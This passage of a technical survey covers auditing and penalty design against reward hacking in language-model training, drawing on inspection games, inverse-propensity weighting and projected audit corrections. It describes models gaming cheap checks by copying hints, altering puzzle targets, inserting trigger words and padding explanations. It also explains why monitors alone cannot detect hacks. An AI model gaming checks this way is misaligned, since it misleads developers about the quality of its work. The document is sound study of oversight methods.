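Polinsky and Shavell describe how authorities can reduce the risk while keeping the threat, by letting offenders report themselves for a fine just under $pf$. In the company above, an employee who confesses would pay slightly less than $50 instead of facing a 1% chance of paying $5,000. Deterrence hardly changes, and the company no longer has to discover those cases itself.

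### When the auditor also chooses

In Becker's model, the authorities choose $p$ and $f$ and commit to them. In a second group of models, the auditor must pay for each check and decide when one is worthwhile.

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied contracts between people whose fortunes are private unless someone pays to verify them. The cost of verification helps explain why so much lending is plain debt. A lender who is owed a fixed sum has no reason to inspect a borrower who pays in full, and can pay for verification only when a borrower reports being unable to. Auditing only weak passes follows the same principle, because a check is useful only where a false claim would benefit whoever makes it.

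The auditor needn't check every suspicious claim. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that in very general circumstances a tax authority does best to audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers it finds truthful. The reward gives honest taxpayers a reason to welcome an audit. The $a$, $b$, $c$ scheme provides no such reason, since a correct answer earns $a$ whether or not it is audited.

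Das and colleagues extend this line of work to many people who can choose among several false claims. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the auditor checks each high claim with probability $p$, someone entitled to the low payment gets $2-4p$ on average by lying and 1 by being honest. Auditing just over a quarter of the high claims therefore makes honesty the better choice, and the low claims need no audits. Das and colleagues prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the auditor in their model, even if the claimants settle on the pattern of lies that is worst for the auditor. The model assumes that punishing costs the auditor nothing and that the auditor collects the penalties.

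In all of these cases the auditor announces a plan and then carries it out. An *inspection game* drops that assumption and lets the two sides choose at the same time. Suppose that a violation gains 3 and carries a fine of 6, the same numbers as a LeetCode hack under the reflected penalty. A check costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 5 to the inspector. The payoffs, with the potential violator's first, are:

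| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −3, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the other player complies, so checking wastes money. Once the inspector stops, the other player does better by violating, and then the inspector does better by checking again. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each player randomizes with probabilities that make the other indifferent between their options.

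Let $p$ be the probability of a check and $v$ the probability of a violation. A violation earns $3-6p$ on average, against 0 for complying, so the violator is indifferent at $p=1/2$. A check earns $5v-1$ on average, against 0 for not checking, so the inspector is indifferent at $v=1/5$. If a check costs $k$ and a catch is worth $r$, the general solution is

$$p^* = \frac{g}{f}, \qquad v^* = \frac{k}{r}.$$

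A heavier fine reduces how often the inspector checks but doesn't change the violation rate. If the fine rises from 6 to 30 (lowering $c$ from −2.5 to −26.5), the inspector checks 10% of the time instead of 50%, and the other player still violates 20% of the time. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, credit George Tsebelis with using this game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the error of assuming that an opponent who reacts to you acts with a fixed probability.

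The paradox disappears if the inspector can make a binding commitment, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. With a fine of 30, an inspector who credibly announces a check rate slightly above 10% makes every violation unprofitable on average, so violations stop. The inspector spends about 0.1 per round and catches nobody. This is a good result, but each check now looks like wasted money, so the inspector is always tempted to stop checking.

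Committing to an audit rate is easy within a training run, because engineers can write the rate into the code before the run starts. The temptation to audit less returns between runs, when a record of clean audits makes the next audit budget look easy to cut.

Commitment also works only while the inspector has checks left to make. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the inspectee can count. For one visit over three periods, a single intended violation, and a penalty equal to the gain from a successful violation, the formula gives a 1/4 probability of visiting in the first period. If the visit is still unused, the probability is 1/3 in the second period, and otherwise the inspector visits in the third. When the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspectee complies until the visit, after which nothing prevents a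 violation.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) also assume that the auditor commits to a policy, but they make punishment, like auditing, a burden on the auditor. Their main example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. Harsh punishments create a fearful workplace, which harms the hospital whether or not it catches anyone. The hospital chooses how severe to make the punishment and how to divide its audits among the records, knowing that an employee will go for the most rewarding one.

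Suppose that an employee would gain 0.6 by snooping on a celebrity's record and 0.2 by snooping on a neighbor's. The hospital can audit only one of the two. If it catches the employee, they gain nothing and suffer a punishment $x$. Without punishment, the hospital does best by auditing the celebrity's record 75% of the time, which still leaves an average gain of 0.15 from either record. With $x \approx 0.35$ and audits split 63% to 37% between the celebrity's record and the neighbor's, the average gain from either falls to zero. A harsher punishment would harm the hospital more without preventing any more snooping, so the best penalty is no longer the largest one available. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets.

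### Knowing the odds

This argument requires the audited party to respond to the product of the audit rate and the fine. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people act on the probability and punishment they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. If an agency spends more on checks, the extra checks may deter nobody until people notice them. Human offenders can at least learn about the penalties by reading the law or hearing about a colleague who lost a job.

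People don't need to calculate, because they can also learn from results. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version of the inspection game, citizens sometimes copy other citizens who have done better, and inspectors do the same with other inspectors. When both populations are very large, the share of violators rises whenever $g > pf$ and falls whenever $g < pf$, even though no player works out either side of the inequality. In small populations, chance can decide the outcome, and one behavior eventually disappears. Violations then usually disappeared under heavy fines and under fines only slightly above the gain, while moderate fines were the least effective at eliminating them.

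A policy in ordinary training is in the same position as those imitators, because it receives rewards for sampled outputs but not the values of $p$ or $c$. In the table, one LeetCode scheme has $p=0.5$ and $c=-2.5$, and another has $p=0.01$ and $c=-296.5$. A hack averages exactly 0.5 under both, so Becker's condition treats them as equivalent. Among the policy's first 50 hacks, the first scheme would catch about 25. The second has a 60% chance of catching none, in which case each of the 50 hacks has received a reward of 3.5 and the training data contains no penalties.

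## The case for audits as a random sample of the true reward

From a statistical perspective, audits are meant to get a hack's average reward right. Developers can use a random sample of audits to estimate how far off the cheap rewards are, then correct them by that amount. On this view, audits don't need to deter hacking, as long as each caught hack is given enough weight to account for the hacks that nobody checked.

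### A human in the counterfactual loop

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this idea for systems that act faster than people can review them. Whenever a decision calls for human judgment, the system predicts what a person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. In a very small, randomly chosen share of cases, it also consults the person, who may take days to answer. The human is in the *counterfactual loop*, because every decision depends on a predicted opinion and the system only occasionally collects a real one.

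Suppose a trading system makes a million purchases a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being audited. One reviewer then has about ten purchases a day to study. The audit rate can't fall to zero, because the system needs examples to predict from and the reviewer needs practice.

As long as the system can't predict which decisions the coin will select for review, those decisions are a fair sample of all its decisions, and it could do well on them and badly on the rest only by luck. Gold items, which developers prepare in advance, don't offer this assurance. But random review only gives assurance about average performance. A mistake that the trading system makes once a day would be reviewed about once in 270 years.

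### Learning from a tenth of the rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a related training problem, *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes, but researchers judge it by its reward on all of them. The agent could ignore the other episodes, but it would then learn very slowly. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if it saw its reward on every episode.

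Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose true reward comes from a person's detailed inspection. After a few inspections, the robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that visible dirt is a guide that is even easier to check. It could also learn when these guides fail. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user happy without improving the inspection result, so a robot that pursues the true reward has no reason to do it. This assumes that inspectors look under the rug, and that the robot has seen enough inspections to learn that they do. A few inspections may not contain enough information to determine a complicated reward.

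As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the agent its reward on only a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They proposed Atari games next, since an agent could learn to rely on the score displayed on the screen. In a harder version, the agent could alter the display without changing the real score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. This showed that agents can learn from sparse feedback. But because the feedback came from non-experts, the experiment didn't test whether a few trusted labels can correct a flawed signal.

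Sparse labels also make slow, careful overseers affordable. If grading an output costs ten times as much as producing it, grading every output multiplies the total cost by 11, while grading one in 100 adds only 10%.

Uniform sampling works badly when some decisions matter much more than others. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 decisions have $1 at stake and one has $1,000. A random sample of 100 decisions will miss the large one about 90% of the time, even though it accounts for half of the total. *Importance sampling* deals with this by including large decisions 1,000 times as often and dividing their rewards by 1,000. Every sampled reward is then about $1, and both kinds of decision contribute the right amount on average. But developers have to recognize the important decisions in advance, and weighting won't help much if there are only a handful to learn from.

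### Correcting the cheap reward

The same kind of division turns audits into a correction. Let $w$ be an output's cheap reward and $t$ its true reward. Let $m$ be 1 if auditors check the output, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 if they don't. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = w + \frac{m}{p}\,(t-w).$$

An unaudited output keeps its cheap reward. An audited output gets its cheap reward plus $1/p$ times the error that the audit revealed. At an audit rate of 10%, each error counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar errors in outputs that weren't audited. Statisticians call this *inverse-propensity weighting* (IPW), where the propensity is $p$, the probability of an audit. Li and colleagues credit it to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

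The corrected reward is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true reward on average. Since $m$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the average of $m/p$ is 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = w + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m}{p}\right](t-w) = w + (t-w) = t.$$

This proof holds even if the cheap reward is biased or full of loopholes, because its requirements all concern the audits. Moya and colleagues, who use the same weights to correct the policy's update, note that every accepted output must have some chance of being audited and that the auditors' labels must be free of systematic errors. If auditors never check very long outputs, hacks in those outputs keep their full reward, and no weighting can fix that. The audit rate can vary between outputs, as long as developers divide each correction by that output's own rate.

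The price of being unbiased is noise. The variance of $m$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(t-w)^2.$$

The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 9 at an audit rate of 10% and 99 at 1%. It multiplies the squared error of the cheap reward, so outputs that cheap feedback graded correctly add no noise. More accurate cheap feedback therefore makes the corrected reward more precise, though the corrected reward is unbiased either way.

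Take 1,000 Countdown-Code outputs, made up of 400 correct answers, 100 hacks and 500 failures, and let the true reward for a hack be 0.2, the same as for a failure. The average cheap reward is 0.70 and the average true reward is 0.60. Auditors check 10% of the 500 weak passes, which on average means 50 audits and 10 caught hacks. Each caught hack receives a correction of

$$\frac{0.2-1.2}{0.1} = -10,$$

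which takes its reward from 1.2 to −8.8. Ten such corrections lower the total by 100 and the average by 0.10, to the true value of 0.60.

If the auditors catch 7 hacks, the corrected average is 0.63, and if they catch 13, it is 0.57. The corrected average has a standard deviation of 0.03. Ignoring the cheap rewards and averaging the true rewards of 100 random outputs would take twice as many audits and still give a standard deviation of about 0.05. If a better cheap check let through only 25 hacks, the standard deviation would fall to 0.015. To reach 0.015 with the original check, auditors would have to examine about 31% of the weak passes.

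These figures are averages over a batch, but training also depends on individual rewards, which are much noisier. In this example, a hack whose true reward is 0.2 receives either 1.2 or −8.8.

### A penalty set by arithmetic

For a hack, the cheap reward is $a$. If developers want hacks to receive $c$ on average, the formula gives a caught hack

$$a + \frac{c-a}{p}.$$

IPW is therefore an amplified penalty, even though its derivation doesn't involve deterrence. If the target is the failure reward, so that $c=b$, the expression becomes $a-(a-b)/p$, which is the penalty at which hacking stops being worthwhile under Becker's condition. For LeetCode audits at a rate of 1%, this penalty is −296.5. The two derivations give the same number because both set the average reward for a hack equal to the reward for a failure.

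In Countdown-Code, the penalties and the noise grow as follows:

| Audit rate | Caught hack's reward if hacks should average 0.2 | Standard deviation of a hack's reward | Caught hack's reward if hacks should average −0.8 | Standard deviation of a hack's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.28 | −2.4 | 1.6 | −5.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | −8.8 | 3.0 | −18.8 | 6.0 |
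| 0.01 | −98.8 | 9.9 | −198.8 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues used the −5.9 penalty in their main test of IPW.

The two views differ on penalties heavier than the formula gives. In Becker's model, heavier penalties are better because fewer audits are needed. A statistician would consider them a mistake because they push the average below the value that developers chose. The formula can also produce a bonus. If auditors also checked one in ten rejected outputs, an audit that found a correct answer wrongly rejected by cheap feedback would raise its reward from 0.2 to 10.2.

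An unbiased reward estimate gives an unbiased update only if the update is linear in the rewards. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the update nonlinear.

### Measuring a model with a cheap judge

Noise in individual rewards matters less when developers only want to know how often a model succeeds. *Prediction-powered inference*, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines it, combines a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one to get a more precise estimate. In its basic form, with $N$ cheaply graded outputs of which experts check a random $n$, the estimate is

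$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} (t_i-w_i).$$

This is the average cheap grade plus the average error that the audits found.

Suppose an AI judge passes 7,000 of 10,000 answers, and experts recheck a random 500, of which the judge passed 350. The experts reject 60 of the 350 and accept 10 that the judge had failed, so they pass 300 in total. The judge's pass rate on the sample was therefore 10 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from its 70% pass rate on all the answers gives a corrected estimate of 60%. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the expert labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take almost 900 expert labels.

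Simply replacing the judge's 500 verdicts with the experts' would remove only 5% of the judge's bias and leave the estimate at 69.5%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels doesn't generally remove the AI's bias from training data either. They compute the training loss with AI labels, use the human-labeled pairs to estimate how much the AI labels distort it, and subtract that amount. They also reweight the human-labeled pairs if the responses came from a different model. On sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks, the results were close to those of training entirely on human labels.

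A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge in the example passed answers at random, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the developers would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's grades an adjustable weight, which can drop to zero when the grades are useless.

More cheap grades can't replace expert labels either. With ten million judged answers instead of 10,000, the standard error would still be 1.6 points, since nearly all of it comes from the 500 expert labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for training updates. Unless the cheap and true signals are perfectly correlated, more cheap labels can't reduce the variance of this family of unbiased estimates below a floor proportional to $1/n$.

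Frankel and colleagues propose accepting some bias in exchange for less noise, by giving the experts' correction a weight below 1. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best weight is

$$\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $B$ is the bias of the cheap signal and $S$ is the variance in the true signal that the cheap one can't explain. The judge above has a bias of 10 points, and the best weight is 0.98, so the developers should apply almost the full correction. If its bias were only 1 point and $S$ stayed the same, the best weight would be 0.30.

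Their method estimates these quantities and adjusts the weight during training. It did better than earlier semi-supervised methods in experiments with models of up to three billion parameters. But leaving some bias in place is risky when the policy can hack its reward, because training can turn a few hacks into many, and the method has only a few trusted labels to detect the increase.

### Fresh audits or old error rates?

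Developers could measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct later models' pass rates, without auditing each model, but only if every model's work is about equally hard to grade. Suppose a judge never passes a failure, and passes 85% of successes on short tasks but only 40% on long ones. If an agent succeeds on 60% of long tasks, the judge will pass 24% of its attempts. A correction based on short tasks would divide this by 0.85 and put the agent's success rate at 28%.

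Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of real web agents in which the drop was about as steep. Three AI judges recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits whenever there is a budget for them, combined with *augmented* IPW. This replaces the cheap grade $w$ with a prediction $\hat t$ of the expert's verdict, based on the judge's verdict, the length of the run and anything else that helps:

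$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat t_i + \frac{m_i}{p_i}\,(t_i-\hat t_i)\right].$$

In effect, this is the counterfactual loop with a correction for bad predictions. The estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the model's prediction for an output never uses that output's own expert label.

In a simulated benchmark of four agents, corrections based on old error rates misestimated one agent's success rate by 24.5 points on average and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.3 points. In another simulation, experts audited 12% of runs and the typical error was about 2 points, while a correction built from 4,800 older labels was off by almost 8 points.

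Auditing the most uncertain runs at a higher rate made little difference, since uniform audits had only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation. Stopping early was a bigger problem. When evaluators looked at the results after every run, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only about half of the simulations. A wider interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%.

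Because the data were partly synthetic, these results mostly confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. Ameur and colleagues say tests on real agents with live judges are still needed.

### Teaching the judge

Expert labels can also improve the cheap signal. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (2025) considers fields such as medicine and law, which often have a little expert data and plenty of less reliable feedback. It proves that cheap feedback reduces the amount of expert data needed to learn the true best policy if the feedback meets certain conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so feedback that fails them may still help.

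Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how well models can be trained with a limited number of expert grades. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. The judge was another copy of the model being trained, and a stronger Claude model served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised those scores (out of 100) by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton used these gains as the benchmark for methods that used fewer expert grades.

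Training against the unimproved judge captured 8% of the gain for the stories and 39% for the plans before the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the judge on the expert's written assessments, trained the policy against it for a few hundred steps, had the expert assess the policy's latest outputs, and repeated the process. For the stories, this captured about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it captured all of the gain with 10 times fewer.

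Putting the expert's advice in the judge's prompt used fewer resources but achieved at most about 35% of the gain. The written assessments also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a judge on the expert's numerical scores alone, the policy began to exploit the judge within 200 steps of every update.

Even the fine-tuning runs on the stories that used the fewest expert grades took 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update, which would be a lot of work for human experts. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. In addition, a language model may be easier for another language model to imitate than a person is.

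Their method improves the judge but, unlike IPW, has no term that cancels the judge's remaining errors. Those errors stay in the reward, and the judge's agreement with the expert declined during training. New expert grades therefore have to arrive before the policy learns to exploit those errors.

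## The case that some outside labels are necessary and a fraction can suffice

Developers would need fewer expert grades if they could detect reward hacking in the data that training already produces. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detection when the cheap reward is the only feedback. They then propose using audits to adjust the direction of each training update without changing the rewards.

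In their deliberately simple model of training, the cheap feedback never changes, and it accepts every correct answer along with a fixed set of wrong ones. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps, so there is no sampling noise. Under these conditions, correctness can fall even though the acceptance rate never does.

### When hacks grow

Let $P_G$, $P_H$ and $P_F$ be the probabilities that the policy produces a correct answer, a hack and a failure. The weak check's acceptance rate is $P_W = P_G + P_H$, and the *hacked share*, $h = P_H/P_W$, is the proportion of accepted answers that are hacks. A rising hacked share doesn't always mean fewer correct answers, because acceptance may rise enough to offset it. If acceptance goes from 50% to 70% and the hacked share starts at 10%, $P_G$ falls only if the hacked share ends above about 36%.

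To find out when the hacked share rises, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_F$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise $\log P_G$, $\log P_H$ and $\log P_F$. Training on the cheap reward moves the parameters along

$$(s_G - s_F) + h\,(s_H - s_G),$$

up to a positive factor. The policy moves toward correct answers and away from failures, with an extra pull toward hacks that depends on how many of the weak passes are hacks. The hacked share grows if this movement raises $\log P_H$ faster than $\log P_G$, which happens when

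$$\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_F)}_{\text{leakage}} \;+\; \underbrace{h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} \;>\; 0.$$

*Hack bias* is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common. *Leakage* can have either sign, and it is positive if the direction that favors correct answers over failures favors hacks even more. For example, if failures are usually messy, correct answers tidy and hacks tidier still, then learning to be tidy helps hacks most.

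If a policy chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one failure, and each has its own adjustable score, then leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already outnumber correct answers. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so the tipping point can be anywhere, even outside the range from 0 to 1. If it is outside that range, the hacked share either always grows or always shrinks, whatever its current value.

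Moya and colleagues tested this on toy policies with four shared parameters. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at $4h$, which puts the initial tipping point at 25%. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. They then kept the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the failures. Correctness began to fall much earlier when this made leakage positive, and kept rising when it made leakage strongly negative. Knowing exactly how common hacks were therefore wouldn't have been enough to predict the outcome.

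### Fixed errors and random ones

The analysis depends on the same wrong answers passing every time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) assume instead that errors are random, and so reach a more reassuring conclusion. In their theoretical model of GRPO, wrong answers die out whenever cheap feedback accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and noise only slows this down. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

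Two sources of cheap feedback with the same error rate can affect training differently. Suppose both accept every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. If one picks that 20% at random each time, every wrong answer earns 0.2 on average while a correct answer earns 1, so training moves the policy away from wrong answers. If the other always accepts the same 20% of wrong answers, each of those earns 1, and the reward doesn't favor correct answers over them.

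Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums with decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Egashira and colleagues also tried a check that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models inserted it and did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy leveled off below what they reached with a perfect check. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero because the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output. Both words earned the same reward, so the difference came from the behavior that accompanied each word. That fits the growth condition, although the study didn't measure leakage.

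Persistent errors in feedback don't always grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models for 400 steps on short programming problems with about three tests each. The tests rewarded some wrong programs throughout, but the share of such programs stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. In the main model, replacing the tests with about a hundred others per problem improved the final pass rate on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang had not planted an easy exploit, and the wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes the models already made before training.

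Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model on a reward that was easier to exploit. To explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, the model had to cite the features of the request that mattered. The proxy reward checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. After 150 steps the model was padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The proxy score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

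### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose a program has to round numbers to the nearest integer, and the tests cover only 1.2 and 1.7. One candidate rounds 2.5 up to 3, and another rounds it to 2, the nearest even number. Both pass the tests, and which one is a hack depends on whether the user wants halves rounded up or rounded to the nearest even number.

If two training runs, one for each user, start from the same policy and use the same random choices, they sample the same first batch of programs. The tests return the same rewards, so the updates and the next batch are also the same. By induction, the runs stay identical to the end, and their records match even if developers log every probability and gradient.

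Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this argument:

- **Detection.** A third user might accept either kind of rounding, in which case there are no hacks at all. The record is still the same. A monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with hacks will therefore also raise it in 90% of runs without them.
- **Identification.** Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which programs they are. If a monitor labels the first program correct, it is right for one user and wrong for the other. Its error rates for the two users add up to 100%, so for at least one of them it does no better than a coin flip.
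- **Control.** A developer might try to make hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. Any update that does this for one user makes correct answers less likely for the other, so no rule that uses only the record can guarantee success for both.

More data from the same tests doesn't help, and neither does a monitor that randomizes.

These results rule out guarantees that hold for every possible assignment of correct labels, but they don't imply that every monitor fails. In Countdown-Code, anyone who compares the solution file with the original puzzle can see that the model has changed the target, and a language model reading the file could often detect the change too. Such a monitor succeeds because it uses information about the task that the reward doesn't measure, and it is only as reliable as that information. The proofs therefore show that developers need outside information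 about correctness, which can come from audit labels or from a better understanding of the task.

The limits also apply to a common precaution, which is to penalize the policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. If $K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart they are, then

$$\left|P_H - P_H^{\text{ref}}\right| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

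With $K = 0.02$, the probability of a hack can't differ from the reference policy's by more than 10 percentage points. This bound is useful if the reference policy rarely hacks. But the penalty restricts how far the policy moves in any direction, so it also holds back improvements in correctness.

### Projected audit correction

Audits can supply the missing direction. The obvious approach is to estimate which parameter change would make audited hacks less likely and add it to each update. However, this may also make correct answers less likely, because they often have a lot in common with hacks.

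*Projected audit correction* is designed to avoid this. The ordinary update follows $\nabla P_W$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest. From the audits, the developer estimates $\nabla P_H$, the direction that raises hacks fastest. If the audits are random, this estimate uses the same weights as IPW. The developer then removes the part of $\nabla P_H$ that lies along $\nabla P_W$:

$$d = \nabla P_H - \frac{\nabla P_H \cdot \nabla P_W}{\lVert \nabla P_W \rVert^2}\,\nabla P_W.$$

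The corrected update follows $\nabla P_W - \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $d$ is perpendicular to $\nabla P_W$, a very small step along $d$ leaves acceptance unchanged, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

Take a policy with two parameters, $\nabla P_W = (3, 0)$ and $\nabla P_H = (1, 1)$. Since $P_G = P_W - P_H$, the gradient for correct answers is $(2, -1)$. The projection leaves $d = (0, 1)$. For a very small step, the probabilities change in these proportions:

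| Movement | Acceptance | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Unprojected correction | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Projected correction | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Ordinary update plus 4 × projected correction | +9 | −1 | +10 |

The unprojected correction makes correct answers less likely, while the projected one makes them more likely. But the projected correction is also weaker against hacks, and here $\lambda$ must exceed 3 before hacks become less likely overall. In general, hacks decline when

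$$\lambda \lVert d \rVert^2 > \nabla P_H \cdot \nabla P_W.$$

If almost every weak pass is a hack, $\nabla P_H$ and $\nabla P_W$ are nearly the same, so the projection removes almost all of the correction. The method needs some correct answers to move probability toward.

The formal guarantee also assumes full audit coverage. The audited set must contain every hack that the policy has any chance of producing, throughout the training period. A single new hack outside the set breaks this assumption. The other assumptions are that the probabilities change smoothly, that the policy always has some chance of producing both correct answers and hacks, and, for a bound over time, that the correction stays strong enough in the sense that $\lVert d \rVert^2 \ge \kappa h P_W$ for some fixed $\kappa > 0$. The hacked share at time $t$ then satisfies

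$$h(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,h(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right),$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure toward hacks from the cheap reward. The initial hacked share fades away, but continued pressure can sustain some hacking. With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 2$, for example, the bound levels off at 5%.

Auditing every answer would cost as much as giving up on cheap feedback, so the method is practical only if partial audits suffice. They can work if the resulting correction points away from hacks in general, including unaudited ones. In the toy policies, auditors checked a fixed subset of the possible answers. Hacks remained common when the subset was small and became rarer as it grew. Random audits, by contrast, give a correction in the right direction on average, although a single batch can still point the wrong way.

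The guarantee also depends on cheap feedback never rejecting a correct answer. If it sometimes does, hacks and total correctness can both decline, because the policy may lose correct answers that went unrewarded.

### A test with a small language model

Moya and colleagues tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 112212 becomes 121221211221. The cheap check covers only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also includes a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model can hack the check by copying the hint.

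They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with wrong endings. On test prompts, the resulting policy gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and hacks 39.1% of the time. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 outputs per round, with and without the correction, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Average results on the test prompts were:

| Training | Audit rate | Correct | Hacks |
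|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | 1 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | 0.5 | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | 0.25 | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | 1 | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | 0.5 | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| With unprojected correction | 0.25 | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO alone raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% while almost eliminating correct answers. The projected correction prevented this when auditors checked a quarter of the weak passes, which took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when they checked every one. Checking half gave similar results to checking a quarter, and variation between seeds could explain why the quarter rate did slightly better.

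Correctness improved faster with the projection, but the simpler method without it had caught up by the end of training. With full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

This was a favorable test for sparse audits. Hacks were common from the start, and nearly all of them probably came from copying the hint. The model could already solve the task, so the correction only had to shift the policy from one existing behavior to another. At the initial hack rate, a round of 16 outputs contains about six hacks, and auditing a quarter of weak passes catches one or two of them. If only 1% of outputs were hacks, a run of 320 outputs would contain about three, and the audits would often catch none. The experiment also didn't test mistaken audits, hacks that change during training, or runs longer than 20 rounds.

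### A harder test

Li and colleagues tried the method on Countdown-Code and got much worse results. The original rule ruined their policy within one step. This may be partly because they were training all three billion parameters of their model, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights.

Li and colleagues therefore adapted the method to AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. They redefined "perpendicular" to account for this rescaling, but the original guarantees don't cover the adapted version.

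In the one reported run, about a quarter of outputs were hacks at the start, and auditors checked a random 28% of weak passes. Averaged over the last ten of the 40 steps, 64.8% of outputs were hacks and 18.1% were correct, after 2,006 audits. The correction did better without the projection, with 15.2% hacks and 26.5% correct answers after 1,639 audits. Random sampling can't fully explain these results, because IPW penalties with the same audit rate brought hacks below 1% in the same environment.

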